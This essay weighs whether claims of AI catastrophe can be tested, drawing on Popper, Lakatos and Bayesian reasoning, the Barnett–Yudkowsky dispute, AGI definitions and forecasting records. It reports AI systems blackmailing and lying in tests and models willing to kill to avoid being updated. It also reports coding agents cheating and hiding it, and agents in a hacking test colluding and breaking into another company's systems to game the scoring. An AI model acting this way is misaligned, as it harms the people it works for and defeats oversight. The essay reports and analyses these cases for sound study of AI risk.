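Scientists seldom test a theory by itself. To predict a planet's path from Newton's law of gravity, an astronomer also has to assume which other bodies are pulling on it. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's law and supposed that an unknown planet was responsible. In 1846 they found Neptune close to where Urbain Le Verrier had calculated it would be. Mercury was straying too, so Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan. Nobody found Vulcan, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit without it.

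Le Verrier blamed an extra assumption both times and was right once. This was reasonable even when he was wrong, because he gave astronomers something new to look for.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos built a test on this idea. He described a research programme as a hard core of beliefs its supporters refuse to give up, surrounded by assumptions they will change. The programme is progressive if those changes lead to predictions of new facts and some of the predictions come true. It is degenerating if its supporters only find ways to explain facts they already know. Lakatos's example of a degenerating programme was Marxism, whose followers expected revolution in the most industrialised countries and later explained why it had come in Russia. He thought a degenerating programme could recover, so failing his test does not prove a programme false.

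In 2011 the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Johan Braeckman classified the ways people protect beliefs from evidence. Some, which they call immunising strategies, are excuses that people add to a belief, as when a psychic fails a test and blames the mood in the room. Others, which they call epistemic defence mechanisms, are part of the belief itself. People who believe in a conspiracy, for example, expect the conspirators to hide the evidence, so finding none doesn't surprise them. Either kind of defence can put a belief out of reach of criticism.

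The claim that a clever AI would hide its intentions is hard to criticise in this way, because its proponents can explain a lack of evidence as successful hiding. That alone is no reason to reject the claim, since spies and fraudsters do hide their intentions. We need a way to judge how much the absence of evidence should count against it.

### What an observation is worth

Probability theory gives a more precise version of Popper's complaint. Call the hypothesis H and the observation E. Suppose someone is 30% confident in H, and thinks E has a 50% chance of happening if H is true and a 20% chance if H is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The overall chance of seeing E is

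P(E) = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.29

In 0.15 of that 0.29, H is true as well. If E happens, confidence in H should therefore become

P(H|E) = 0.15 / 0.29 ≈ 0.52

There is a 0.71 chance that E doesn't happen, and H is true in 0.15 of that too, since E is as likely as not when H is true. If E doesn't happen, confidence should become

P(H|not E) = 0.15 / 0.71 ≈ 0.21

The two figures, weighted by how likely each result is, average out to the original 30%. The weighted average always equals the starting confidence, so people can never expect in advance that an observation will, on average, make them more confident. If seeing E would raise their confidence in H, not seeing E must lower it. If E is equally likely whether H is true or false, the likelihood ratio is 1 and seeing E should not change their confidence.

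The rise and the fall in confidence can be very different in size. Suppose E has a 10% chance of happening if H is true and a 1% chance if it is false. Seeing E would raise confidence in H from 30% to 81%, while not seeing it would lower confidence only to 28%. Someone can therefore be right to treat one bad incident as important evidence and one uneventful test as almost no evidence. But uneventful tests add up, and after ten separate ones, confidence should have fallen from 30% to 14%.

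### The dispute over friendly chatbots

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) apply Popper's complaint to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They founded the start-up Mechanize, and they begin by saying that their critics think their work will destroy the world. They would have a lot to lose if governments stopped AI development, as the book urges. That is a reason to check how they present the evidence, but it doesn't make their argument wrong.

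The book argues that companies can train an AI to behave in certain ways but cannot choose the motives that develop inside it. Evolution shaped humans to pass on their genes, but humans invented birth control. Similarly, an AI that learns to act helpfully might have a different goal, one that leads to helpful behaviour under ordinary conditions. Once it became powerful enough, it would pursue that goal in ways that killed everyone as a side effect.

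According to Barnett and colleagues, the chapter that makes this argument contains a conversation between two aliens and a story about a fictional company, but almost no research on real AI. They ask what the theory predicts about the weaker systems that exist now, without demanding a murderous superintelligence as proof. If it predicts nothing about those systems, they call it "functionally unfalsifiable".

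The nearest thing to such evidence that they found is on the book's website, in *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, from the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It lists six cases:

- An early version of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in tests, lied about its goals, faked legal documents and tried to write malware that would spread by itself. Anthropic believed that the released version behaved roughly like other models on the market.
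- In a scenario that Anthropic made up, nine out of ten models from several companies were willing to kill a human to avoid being updated, or at least acted as if they were.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on difficult programming tasks. One user reported that it apologised when caught and then cheated again in places that were harder to spot.
- Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, produced antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler".
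- ChatGPT flattered its users excessively after an update.
- Chatbots reportedly drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

The supplement presents this list as just what we should expect if AI has "alien drives", and as a poor fit for the theory that making AI nice is easy. Barnett and colleagues reply that the behaviour is not alien. Hitler was human, and they think "human drives" would explain all six cases better. They add that such behaviour is rare.

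Suppose a reader starts out equally confident in all three theories and guesses how likely cases like these would be under each one. The figures are only illustrative.

| Theory | Confidence before | Chance of such cases | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has alien drives | 33% | 90% | 43% |
| AI has human-like flaws that companies can correct | 33% | 90% | 43% |
| AI is easy to make nice | 33% | 30% | 14% |

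The cases count against the theory that niceness is easy, as the supplement claims, but they don't favour alien drives over human-like flaws. Barnett and colleagues go further and say the evidence points to human drives. To show this, they would have to explain why each case was less likely if AI has alien drives, but they discuss only Grok. The supplement also describes odder behaviour, such as chatbots drifting into gibberish when left to talk to each other, and a Claude model playing *Minecraft* that kept walling players into a small box to protect them.

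Barnett and colleagues also make two inconsistent complaints. They say the theory is compatible with anything, but also that it predicts we should by now have caught AIs plotting to kill everyone, which we rarely if ever do. If the theory predicts that, it is falsifiable, and the evidence so far counts against it. The charge of unfalsifiability applies better to how Yudkowsky and Soares respond to evidence. The two were writing about the dangers of AI long before chatbots existed. Barnett and colleagues say that they did not foresee how easy it would be to make systems this capable behave in a friendly way, and that they now maintain their theory was always compatible with it. In Lakatos's terms, that would be a degenerating programme. Barnett and colleagues compare it to theology, a comparison they would not make for belief in a flat Earth, which is false but at least starts from something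 people observe.

### Cookies at the office

The supplement calls the behaviour of language models a "noisy" source of evidence, because companies trained the models repeatedly until they said they were friendly, and they would say so whatever was going on inside them. This is correct, at least for the models' claims of friendliness. If a model is certain to claim friendliness whether or not it is friendly, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the claim provides no evidence.

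Barnett and colleagues answer that we could say the same of anyone. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous, or might be trying to poison everybody. Most conceivable reasons for sharing cookies may not be generous, but we still eat them unless we have specific evidence of a plot.

The example helps them less than it seems to, because a poisoner would bring cookies too. The cookies are hardly any evidence that a colleague is harmless. We eat them because we know from long experience of human beings that very few people poison their colleagues. Nobody has comparable experience of superintelligent machines, so the dispute is mostly about what to believe before looking at how an AI behaves. Barnett and colleagues think AI resembles the people whose writing it learned from. Yudkowsky and Soares think that most of the goals that could make an AI act nicely would lead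 to disaster if a powerful AI pursued them.

In *Against Doom & Pause AI*, Gyges compares this kind of counting to a creationist argument. Creationists say that working proteins could never have evolved, because almost no possible proteins work. That would follow only if evolution picked proteins at random, which it doesn't, and companies don't pick AI systems at random either. A defender of the book can answer that training selects for behaviour that looks good to the trainers, and that a bad motive might produce such behaviour as reliably as a good one. Researchers can study how often it does, rather than relying on counts of possible minds.

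The supplement recommends watching how AIs behave in unusual and high-pressure situations, because a truly helpful AI and one with strange drives would both be helpful in typical cases. This is a real test, and the six cases are part of it. But anyone who counts bad behaviour under pressure as evidence for the theory must also count good behaviour as evidence against it. If models behaved well in such tests year after year, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to become less confident, even if each test made only a small difference.

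### Dangers that appear late

Some dangers do stay hidden until it is too late. A fraudster who plans to disappear with a large loan will repay the small ones on time, so the bank can't tell from a good record whether a borrower is a fraudster. In an interview with the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares argued that an AI that mostly does what people want during training might stop doing so if it became more capable.

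Barnett and colleagues' essay drew a similar reply on the Effective Altruism Forum. A reader pointed out that people can already think of a strategy an AI could use to deceive its trainers. Current models may be unable to carry it out, but a future one might, so an argument can give us reason to worry before any experiment does. The reader added that when researchers produce the behaviour in a laboratory, critics dismiss the set-up as artificial, although it was only meant to show that the danger was plausible.

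Bad behaviour might, then, be invisible until AI is powerful. But if a theory predicts that weak AI will behave well whether or not powerful AI is dangerous, nothing weak AI does can support it. Someone who holds this theory can't dismiss chatbots' good behaviour as proving nothing and then cite their blackmail and cheating as confirmation. They could more reasonably hold that some lessons from today's models will carry over to more powerful ones, in which case good and bad results would both be some evidence. The supplement comes close to this view when it says that language models are worth studying but that nobody knows how much they have in common with a smarter-than-human AI.

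The idea that the danger is hidden also doesn't explain why anyone should be nearly certain of disaster. Critics say that anyone who understood AI well enough to be sure of disaster could also predict something surprising along the way. An astronomer who knows that an asteroid will hit the Earth can also say where it will appear in the sky next Tuesday. Yudkowsky has answered that outcomes can be easier to predict than the steps that lead to them. For example, anyone can predict that the best chess programs will beat an amateur, even though nobody can predict each of their moves.

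He is right that this sometimes happens. But we are sure about the chess program because we have seen thousands of finished games, and nobody has seen a finished contest between humanity and a superintelligence. The comparison also assumes that the two would be opponents, which is part of what he has to show.

Another reader on the forum argued against Barnett and colleagues without assuming that AI would have alien drives. This reader thought that an ordinary human who became superintelligent would be dangerous too, because they would have preferences that other people don't share. If so, the danger remains even if AI turns out to be very human. Someone objected, correctly, that this is no longer Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, but it may still be a good one. It becomes an immunising strategy only if proponents switch between the two arguments whenever one is criticised.

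### Is the opposite view any easier to test?

Suppose two forecasters both expect AI to become more capable over the next five years while remaining helpful. One thinks a later system will kill everyone, and the other thinks AI will go on being helpful. Nothing they expect to see in those five years can settle their disagreement. Some people who share Yudkowsky's fears conclude that it is unfair to call only the pessimist's view untestable, because the same observations can't test the optimist's view either.

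Others reply that a claim can be falsifiable even when its negation is not. A single eruption would refute "This volcano will never erupt", but no number of quiet years would refute "This volcano will erupt some day".

The two arguments use different definitions. Popper asked whether each theory, taken alone, rules anything out, and a statement can do that even if its opposite doesn't. A likelihood ratio compares two theories, so an observation that is three times as likely under one as under the other always supports the first exactly as much as it counts against the second. Even a quiet year counts a little against the eruption if the eruption had some chance of happening that year.

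By Popper's definition, the book's thesis is falsifiable. *IABIED Book Review* quotes it as applying to any superintelligence that people build "using anything remotely like current techniques". If somebody built one that way and humanity was still flourishing a century later, the thesis would be effectively refuted. Proponents could defend it only by saying that the techniques had been too different, so they should specify beforehand what would count as different. A catastrophe would likewise falsify the claim that superintelligence will be safe. Neither test helps people who must decide now whether to let companies build superintelligence.

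People therefore have to judge the two theories by what they predict about earlier events, where a definite theory has an advantage over a vague one. For example, an experiment might have four possible results. The definite theory gives the first result an 80% chance and divides the rest equally among the other three, while the vague theory gives each result 25%. If the first result occurs, the evidence favours the definite theory by a factor of 3.2. If any other result occurs, it favours the vague theory by a factor of 3.75. Supporters of the vague theory take less risk, so they deserve less credit when the result fits their theory.

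People who share Yudkowsky's fears say that he and his allies did make predictions that could have proved wrong. They expected machines with general abilities that would pursue goals, when most people thought nothing of the kind would exist in their lifetimes. That prediction has held up better than the majority view. But it doesn't help to decide between Yudkowsky and someone who also expected powerful AI and thinks people will be able to control it.

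The same goes for the prediction that AI would find unwanted ways to score well. A commenter on the forum pointed out that researchers had seen this before Yudkowsky wrote about it. In a 1998 experiment, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle got a reward for moving towards a goal and no penalty for moving away, so it rode in circles. In 2004, a Lego robot that got a reward for staying on a track learned to go back and forth along one straight stretch. Anyone familiar with the field would have expected more cases like these, whether or not they thought AI would cause extinction.

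Some earlier expectations seem to have failed. Gyges quotes an old debate about whether a "brain in a box in a basement" could suddenly outgrow human society. Present AI needs too much computing power and electricity to fit in a basement, and only a few companies can build the leading systems. Gyges says that anyone who feared disaster partly because they thought the basement scenario was possible should now be less afraid, which is correct if nothing else has changed. He then infers that because the pessimists haven't changed their minds, they don't base their view on evidence. This inference goes too far, because AI has also advanced faster than many people expected, which could have raised their estimate of the risk by as much as the hardware requirements lowered it. It would be fair to ask them how much each development changed their estimate.

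### Abilities nobody can foresee

Sceptics often ask how exactly an AI would kill everyone. The scientist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, thinks this request is understandable but hard for proponents to meet. They don't want to publish detailed scenarios that might help cause a disaster. They also expect a superintelligence to see possibilities that people miss, so they cannot say in advance what it would do. Nielsen doubts that anything short of an actual catastrophe would settle the matter.

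Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, had already described three "persuasion paradoxes" that produce this deadlock. He takes the risk very seriously, but he thinks the arguments for and against it are both fairly weak. In his experience, evidence rarely changes the minds of people who hold strong views on it.

The most convincing argument that AI could destroy the world would be a set of working instructions for doing so, which nobody should write. This is a good reason to be vague in public, but proponents can still show their evidence to a few people they trust. Nielsen recalls that when the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein approached President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, they told him which materials could undergo fission and how an explosion would follow, rather than offering only an intuition.

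A strong enough warning also makes people act, and their actions may prevent the disaster. Sceptics can then say that there was never any danger, while proponents can say that the warning prevented it. Sometimes evidence can show who is right. For example, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, and scientists could check separately that those chemicals destroy ozone and that their levels fell after the agreement. A proponent who says that precautions prevented an AI disaster should be able to point to a similar chain of causes.

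Nielsen's remaining paradox is that if people can describe a route to extinction in detail, finding it doesn't take superhuman intelligence. In the comments under one of Newport's essays, a reader complained that nobody ever explains how AI would kill us all. Another replied that it could shut down electricity, water and telecommunications, after which most people would starve within months. This answer is definite enough to check, since sceptics can ask how well utilities defend themselves and how quickly engineers could restore power. But human attackers could aim for the same disaster. If a sceptic showed that the attack would fail, the proponent could still say that a superintelligence would think of something better.

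"It would find a way" becomes an immunising strategy when proponents give it as the answer to every obstacle a sceptic names. But Nielsen notes that even a superintelligence couldn't break the laws of physics or learn everything about the world by thinking alone. Nobody could have deduced from pure theory that human beings contain DNA, because that depends on how life happened to evolve. Proponents can therefore say which obstacles they expect intelligence to remove, and which will still require experiments, equipment and time.

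Nielsen also shows how to ask about an AI's unforeseeable abilities without assuming it is godlike. He calls a cheap and simple method of destroying the world a "recipe for ruin". We can ask whether such a recipe exists, whether an AI could discover it, whether safeguards would keep people from getting it, and whether anyone who got it would use it. The first question is about physics and chemistry, and people disagree strongly about it even before considering AI. Asking it separately at least lets a sceptic who thinks there are no such recipes and a proponent who thinks there are many see where they disagree.

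*Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak* estimates the chance of doom at between 2% and 20%, but counts as weak the argument that AI will be powerful and that powerful systems can do unpredictable things. If we can't predict what a superintelligence would do, we can't predict that it would kill us. It might just as well find an unexpected way to protect people. Proponents need a separate argument about the machine's goals to show that it would be deadly.

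### When there is always another argument

People can also protect a conclusion by having many arguments for it. The blogger 1a3orn wrote an essay called *On Those Undefeatable Arguments for AI Doom*. Gyges takes from it that people believe in inevitable doom more because the idea is compelling than because of any particular argument, and that having many arguments is not a merit in itself.

Several independent arguments can support a claim better than one. If three witnesses who have never met describe the same car, we should believe them more readily than a single witness. But arguments about AI often share assumptions. If five arguments for doom all assume that AI will improve suddenly, evidence that it improves gradually weakens all five. A proponent who loses one argument and moves to the next should be able to say how much the lost argument had contributed to their belief. Unless it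 had contributed nothing, they should now be less confident.

The same goes for people who doubt that AI is dangerous. They can say that superintelligence is impossible, then that it is far away, then that it will be easy to control. Gyges tries to avoid this by choosing arguments that overlap as little as possible, and he says that if any of them proved wrong, the case for doom would become considerably stronger. The argument he trusts least is that AI will keep needing enormous amounts of energy. He says in advance that if new methods made AI much more efficient, he would worry more about AI that improves itself quickly.

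Such commitments are uncommon, perhaps because people find it comfortable to hold a belief that nothing can threaten. Psychologists have found some experimental support for that explanation, but it applies to sceptics as well as proponents and doesn't show who is right about AI.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been in contact with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them separate. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to find out how the test was scored. According to OpenAI's report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not trace it to its agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public.

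In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport blames OpenAI. He says that millions of software developers use AI agents every day with few problems, but that OpenAI added dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran large numbers of agents without proper containment. He compares this to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway in the hope that one of them will win a navigation contest before it crashes. He expects more such harm if companies continue this way, but calls it "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

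Amodei, by contrast, gave the break-in as one of his two reasons for alarm. Those who share his alarm argue that if people cannot keep control of today's agents, they have little reason to expect to control much more capable ones.

Both readings explain what happened, so it helps to look at what people had said beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares had long warned that AI would pursue ends its makers never intended, and they would expect something like a large attack that nobody requested. But their book also draws a sharp line between "before", when an AI is too weak to escape onto the internet, and "after", when it can kill everyone. The July agents got out of their test and into another company's computers while still nowhere near able to kill everyone, so the line looks less sharp than the book suggests.

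Barnett and colleagues had predicted such an intermediate stage. They compared future AI to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which can't take over the world, and expected AIs that could resist control in some circumstances and not in others. They had also said that the most plausible risks had precedents in existing systems, such as cheating on a test for a better score, and METR's account of the agents' aim is close to that. But they had called harmful behaviour rare and said that models were becoming dramatically more controllable, and neither statement would lead anyone to expect 700 agents to join an attack. They can fairly reply that a hacking test with the usual restrictions removed is weak evidence about ordinary use.

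Newport argued in 2025 that progress had stalled. The trouble with OpenAI's agents is consistent with that view, since he thinks the agents were of a fairly common kind and the trouble came from how OpenAI used them. But he gave this explanation after the event and had not predicted anything like it.

The two readings differ over what would happen in a careful test. Take the hypothesis that AI agents will be hard to control even when companies are careful, and suppose someone is 30% confident in it. Careless tests are likely to go wrong whether or not it is true. Careful ones should go wrong much more often if it is true. With some invented probabilities, confidence would change like this:

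| Observation | Chance if agents are hard to control | Chance if care is enough | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in during a careless test | 60% | 40% | 39% |
| Break-in during a careful test | 30% | 2% | 87% |
| No break-in during a careful test | 70% | 98% | 23% |

If Newport is right about how OpenAI ran its test, the break-in should make people only a little more worried about losing control of AI. A similar break-in at a company that had taken every reasonable precaution would be far more alarming. Evaluators would have to agree before each test which precautions count as reasonable. Otherwise sceptics could blame carelessness whenever a test went wrong, and proponents could say the agents were biding their time whenever one went well.

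One of Newport's readers thought there was already evidence against him, writing that agents from Meta and a model called Kimi K3 had also escaped from their test environments. If so, the problem isn't limited to OpenAI, though the whole industry might still be careless. The same reader challenged Newport's claim that superintelligence is "many, many key technical innovations away", citing a set of reasoning puzzles called ARC-AGI-3. The best models scored below 2% on it early in 2026, and the reader said they had completely solved it by September. That overstates the result, because the near-perfect score depended on extra software that OpenAI had designed. The organisers' like-for-like figure was 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement in six months. Newport doesn't say which result, short of superintelligence itself, would persuade him that fewer innovations are needed than he thought.

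Carelessness and loss of control are not really alternatives either. Newport thinks the companies take such risks because they believe they are racing to build superintelligence. He also thinks they seem incapable of changing, so he wants outsiders to intervene. If he is right, knowing that careful companies could control their agents is not much comfort.

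## Definitions and dates that shift

People who agree on a test in advance can still escape its result by later redefining a term or changing the forecast's date. Suppose a founder predicts AGI by the end of 2027. When that year ends, the founder can call a product already on sale AGI, or say that 2030 was always more realistic. A sceptic who predicted that AGI would not arrive by then can raise the standard for AGI whenever a system is about to meet it.

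### Competing definitions of AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Readers can take "most" to mean most jobs, most hours or most wages, and the definition doesn't specify whether physical work counts. METR compares several other definitions, including one from 1997 that requires systems usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. A 2023 Google DeepMind paper defines five levels of AGI, and a system reaches the lowest by matching unskilled people.

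The vagueness mattered to Microsoft, which stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI could therefore gain by declaring AGI early, and Microsoft by denying it. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the programmer Willison (2026) describes how the companies tried to deal with this conflict. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would count as having achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

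*The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) cites this test as an example of definitions that suit their users' economic arrangements. But according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the agreement added the profit requirement to a test much like the charter's, rather than replacing that test. If so, a system that earned $100 billion without outperforming people at most work would not have counted as AGI. Profit is a poor measure of intelligence because it also depends on prices and competitors, but it is much easier to check than the charter's criterion.

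With billions of dollars at stake, OpenAI and Microsoft first tried to define AGI by a number. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 they made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft independent of OpenAI's technical progress, and Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead.

Forecasters need a definition that strangers can apply. On the forecasting website Metaculus, about 1,800 people have predicted when "weakly general" AI will arrive. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* describes some of the tests an AI must pass to qualify. A single system has to solve the mathematics section of the SAT (an American college entrance exam) from a picture and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

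Metaculus also has a stricter question about the "first general AI system". Manifold's copy of it, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, includes a test in which human judges try to expose the machine during a two-hour conversation. Longterm Wiki lists three more tests: assembling a model Ferrari, answering questions on many academic subjects and solving programming problems.

One system can pass some of these definitions and fail others, as three imaginary examples show:

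| Imaginary system | OpenAI's charter | $100 billion in profits | Metaculus's stricter question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does most office jobs unaided and earns a fortune, but has no robot body | Depends on whether office work is "most" work | Pass | Fail |
| Earns a fortune helping office workers, who check everything it does | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Passes every Metaculus test, but costs too much for anyone to use | Probably fail | Fail | Pass |

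Two people could agree about everything the first system can do and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. The stricter question could also mislead someone who saw only its date. If AI took over most office work years before it could build a model car, office workers would have less time to prepare than the date suggested.

The AI Now Institute, a critic of the AI industry, argues that unclear definitions and time scales make claims about AGI hard to contest. It is right, but the problem also affects its own evidence. The institute cites a survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Unless those researchers had the same definition in mind, we can't tell what they expected the methods to fail at.

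### The motte and the bailey

In *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, the philosopher Shackel (2005) named another kind of shift after a medieval castle. The motte was a stone tower on a mound, safe but dark and damp. The bailey was the pleasant land around it, protected only by a ditch or similar barrier. People lived in the bailey, retreated to the motte when attackers came, and returned when they had gone. In an argument, the bailey is a bold claim someone wants to make, and the motte is a modest one they can defend.

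Shackel was criticising postmodernists who, he said, wrote as though people construct reality but, when challenged, claimed only that people construct their beliefs about it. *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014), on Scott Alexander's earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, helped popularise the term.

Suppose a speaker tells students that AI will do all work by 2030, so they needn't train for a career. A student points out that robots still can't do most plumbing jobs. The speaker asks whether the student seriously denies that AI will change a great deal. The student doesn't deny it, and the following week the speaker repeats the original claim to another audience.

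The same evidence can seem to support both a bold claim and a modest one. Suppose there was a 99% chance that businesses would be adopting AI by now if it were going to do all work by 2030, and a 95% chance if it were only going to change a great deal. The likelihood ratio is 1.04, so adoption hardly favours the bold claim over the modest one. Sceptics can make the same mistake when they call AI a fad, retreat to saying that AI companies exaggerate, and then offer examples of exaggeration as evidence that AI is a fad.

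In a later post on the blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre, Shackel explained that a motte-and-bailey is a set of claims, and that the fallacy is to use arguments for the motte as if they were arguments for the bailey. He also considered cases where different people make the two claims. If an economist says that AI will change a great deal and an entrepreneur says that it will do all work by 2030, neither has retreated from a bold claim to a modest one. Shackel thinks we can still criticise people who declare that they hold the same doctrine, if some of them make the bold claims while others give them cover with the modest ones. That is fair when people share a doctrine, but the economist and the entrepreneur don't share one just because both expect a lot from AI.

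It also helps to look at what the speaker wants people to do. The modest claim would be enough to support a request for more money to retrain workers, but telling students not to train for a career requires the bold one.

A speaker who retreats from the claim that AI will do all work by 2030 has failed to defend it, but somebody else might defend it better. Shackel's statement that the diagnosis is "invariably fatal" to a doctrine therefore goes too far when applied to a prediction.

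### Always twenty years away

According to an old joke, human-level AI is always 20 years away. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) checked this against 257 predictions dating back to 1950, which researchers at Yudkowsky's institute had collected. Of these, 95 included an estimate of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each estimate to a single date, using the midpoint of any range.

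Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 forecasts as expert, and 21 of these (34%) expected AI in 16 to 25 years. So did 13 of the 33 other forecasts (39%). Fifteen forecasts that had already failed followed much the same pattern. One explanation is that forecasters who choose such dates can win attention for something that will soon matter without having to face a failed prediction during their career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested and rejected the theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 forecasts they could check fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

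Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts predicted no better than non-experts, but this finding came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that their spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. They had apparently used a column for whether the prediction *relied on* expert authority, so some forecasters, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error.

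Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation and found that predictions of AI in 10 to 25 years were most common among researchers working on AGI. Such dates made up 54% of their predictions, compared with 47% of futurists', 27% of other AI researchers' and 13% of everyone else's. He thought that every group except the last favoured these dates, though he called the data "incredibly sparse".

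AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a separate flaw in the comparison with failed forecasts. By 2012, a 1995 forecast that AI would arrive in 2005 had failed, but a 1995 forecast for 2035 had not. Failed forecasts are therefore mostly short-range, even if forecasters as a group were choosing sensible dates. AI Impacts made a fairer comparison between all the forecasts from before 2000 and all those since, and the two groups still looked much alike.

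The people who make public predictions aren't typical either. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up version of the collection, suggests that public statements give dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people. The six statements from before 1980 all expected AI in less than 30 years, while the median answer from 63 researchers in an early survey was 50 years.

Even a forecaster who always says "20 years" may be reasoning correctly. AI Impacts notes that some reasonable forecasts look the same after time has passed. Suppose someone thinks AI has the same chance of arriving each year, about 3.4%, which gives it a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. If a year passes without AI, they should still give it a 50% chance of arriving within the next 20 years.

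But the quiet years do count against them. On this view, 60 years without AI had a probability of

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

That is disappointing but not absurd. Saying "two years" for 20 years would be much harder to defend, because the probability of ten failures in a row, each with a probability of 0.5, is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. When a forecaster keeps moving the date, critics should ask how long they have been doing it and how short the original forecast was.

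### What Metaculus forecasters changed

Metaculus forecasts have moved in both directions. The table shows the median dates forecast during 2025 and 2026 for two questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), with the remaining time in brackets.

| When people checked | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
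|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 (5 years) |
| August 2025 | April 2027 (20 months) | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 (24 months) | – |
| June 2026 | June 2028 (24 months) | – |
| July 2026 | August 2028 (25 months) | October 2032 (6 years) |
| October 2026 | September 2027 (11 months) | November 2030 (4 years) |

Between October 2025 and July 2026, the forecast for weakly general AI stayed about two years away. Over the next three months, it moved almost a year earlier, and the forecast for the stricter question moved about two years earlier. Older changes were much larger. The Decoder reports that the median forecast for weakly general AI was 2050 in early 2020, later moved to October 2042, and about a year after that moved to January 2026, which has since passed.

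The questions stayed the same and anybody can look up the old dates, so these changes aren't evasion. The forecasters were also never as sure as a single date suggests. In October 2026 the middle half of the range for the stricter question still ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

The rules leave some room for argument about when the weaker question is settled. Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised* accepts either a demonstration or a confident, credible statement by a system's developers that it could pass. If people dispute the result, question author Anthony and two AI experts he chooses vote on it. Developers have an interest in claiming success, so a public demonstration would be more convincing than their statement.

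An honest update gives the old forecast, the new one and the new evidence behind the change. A forecaster might write, "In January I gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028. I now give it 50% by 2031, because AI agents still fail at most projects that take a person a week." Readers can then check whether the evidence is real and whether it justifies a three-year change. An evasive forecaster gives only the new date, or claims to have meant it all along. Metaculus publishes its old and new median dates, but the median doesn't come with reasons, and it can change because different people have joined in.

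### AI 2027

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain. *AI 2027* gives dates for its claims, so people can check them. In the scenario, AI agents are unreliable but useful to programmers by mid-2025, and the best score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. In March 2027, OpenBrain has an AI that can do any programming task as well as its best engineers, but faster and more cheaply. Superintelligence follows by the end of that year. In one ending, AI wipes out humanity in 2030, and in the other, people slow down in time to keep control.

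The title of AI 2027 caused some confusion about the date. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was already 2028 when the scenario appeared, and some of his co-authors expected it later. They considered 2027 a particularly likely year, but not more likely than all later years combined. They said so at the time, but a title with a single year in it was likely to give readers a different impression.

In June 2025 a blogger called titotal criticised the model behind the dates. It used METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. In one version of the model, each doubling of that length takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 5 months, the next takes 4.5, the one after that 4.05, and so on, and the total can never exceed

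5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

After 50 months the formula gives tasks of infinite length. The table compares this with steady doubling.

| Growth in task length | Steady doubling every 5 months | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| About a thousandfold (10 doublings) | 50 months | 33 months |
| About a millionfold (20 doublings) | 100 months | 44 months |
| About a billionfold (30 doublings) | 150 months | 48 months |

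In the accelerating version, the amount AI still has to improve makes little difference, since needing a millionfold increase instead of a thousandfold one delays the result by less than a year. The assumption about acceleration therefore determines most of the answer, and titotal thought it had too little justification. Some acceleration is plausible, because a person who can manage a 10-year project can probably manage a 20-year one without learning much more. But that doesn't establish when the acceleration starts or whether 10% is the right figure.

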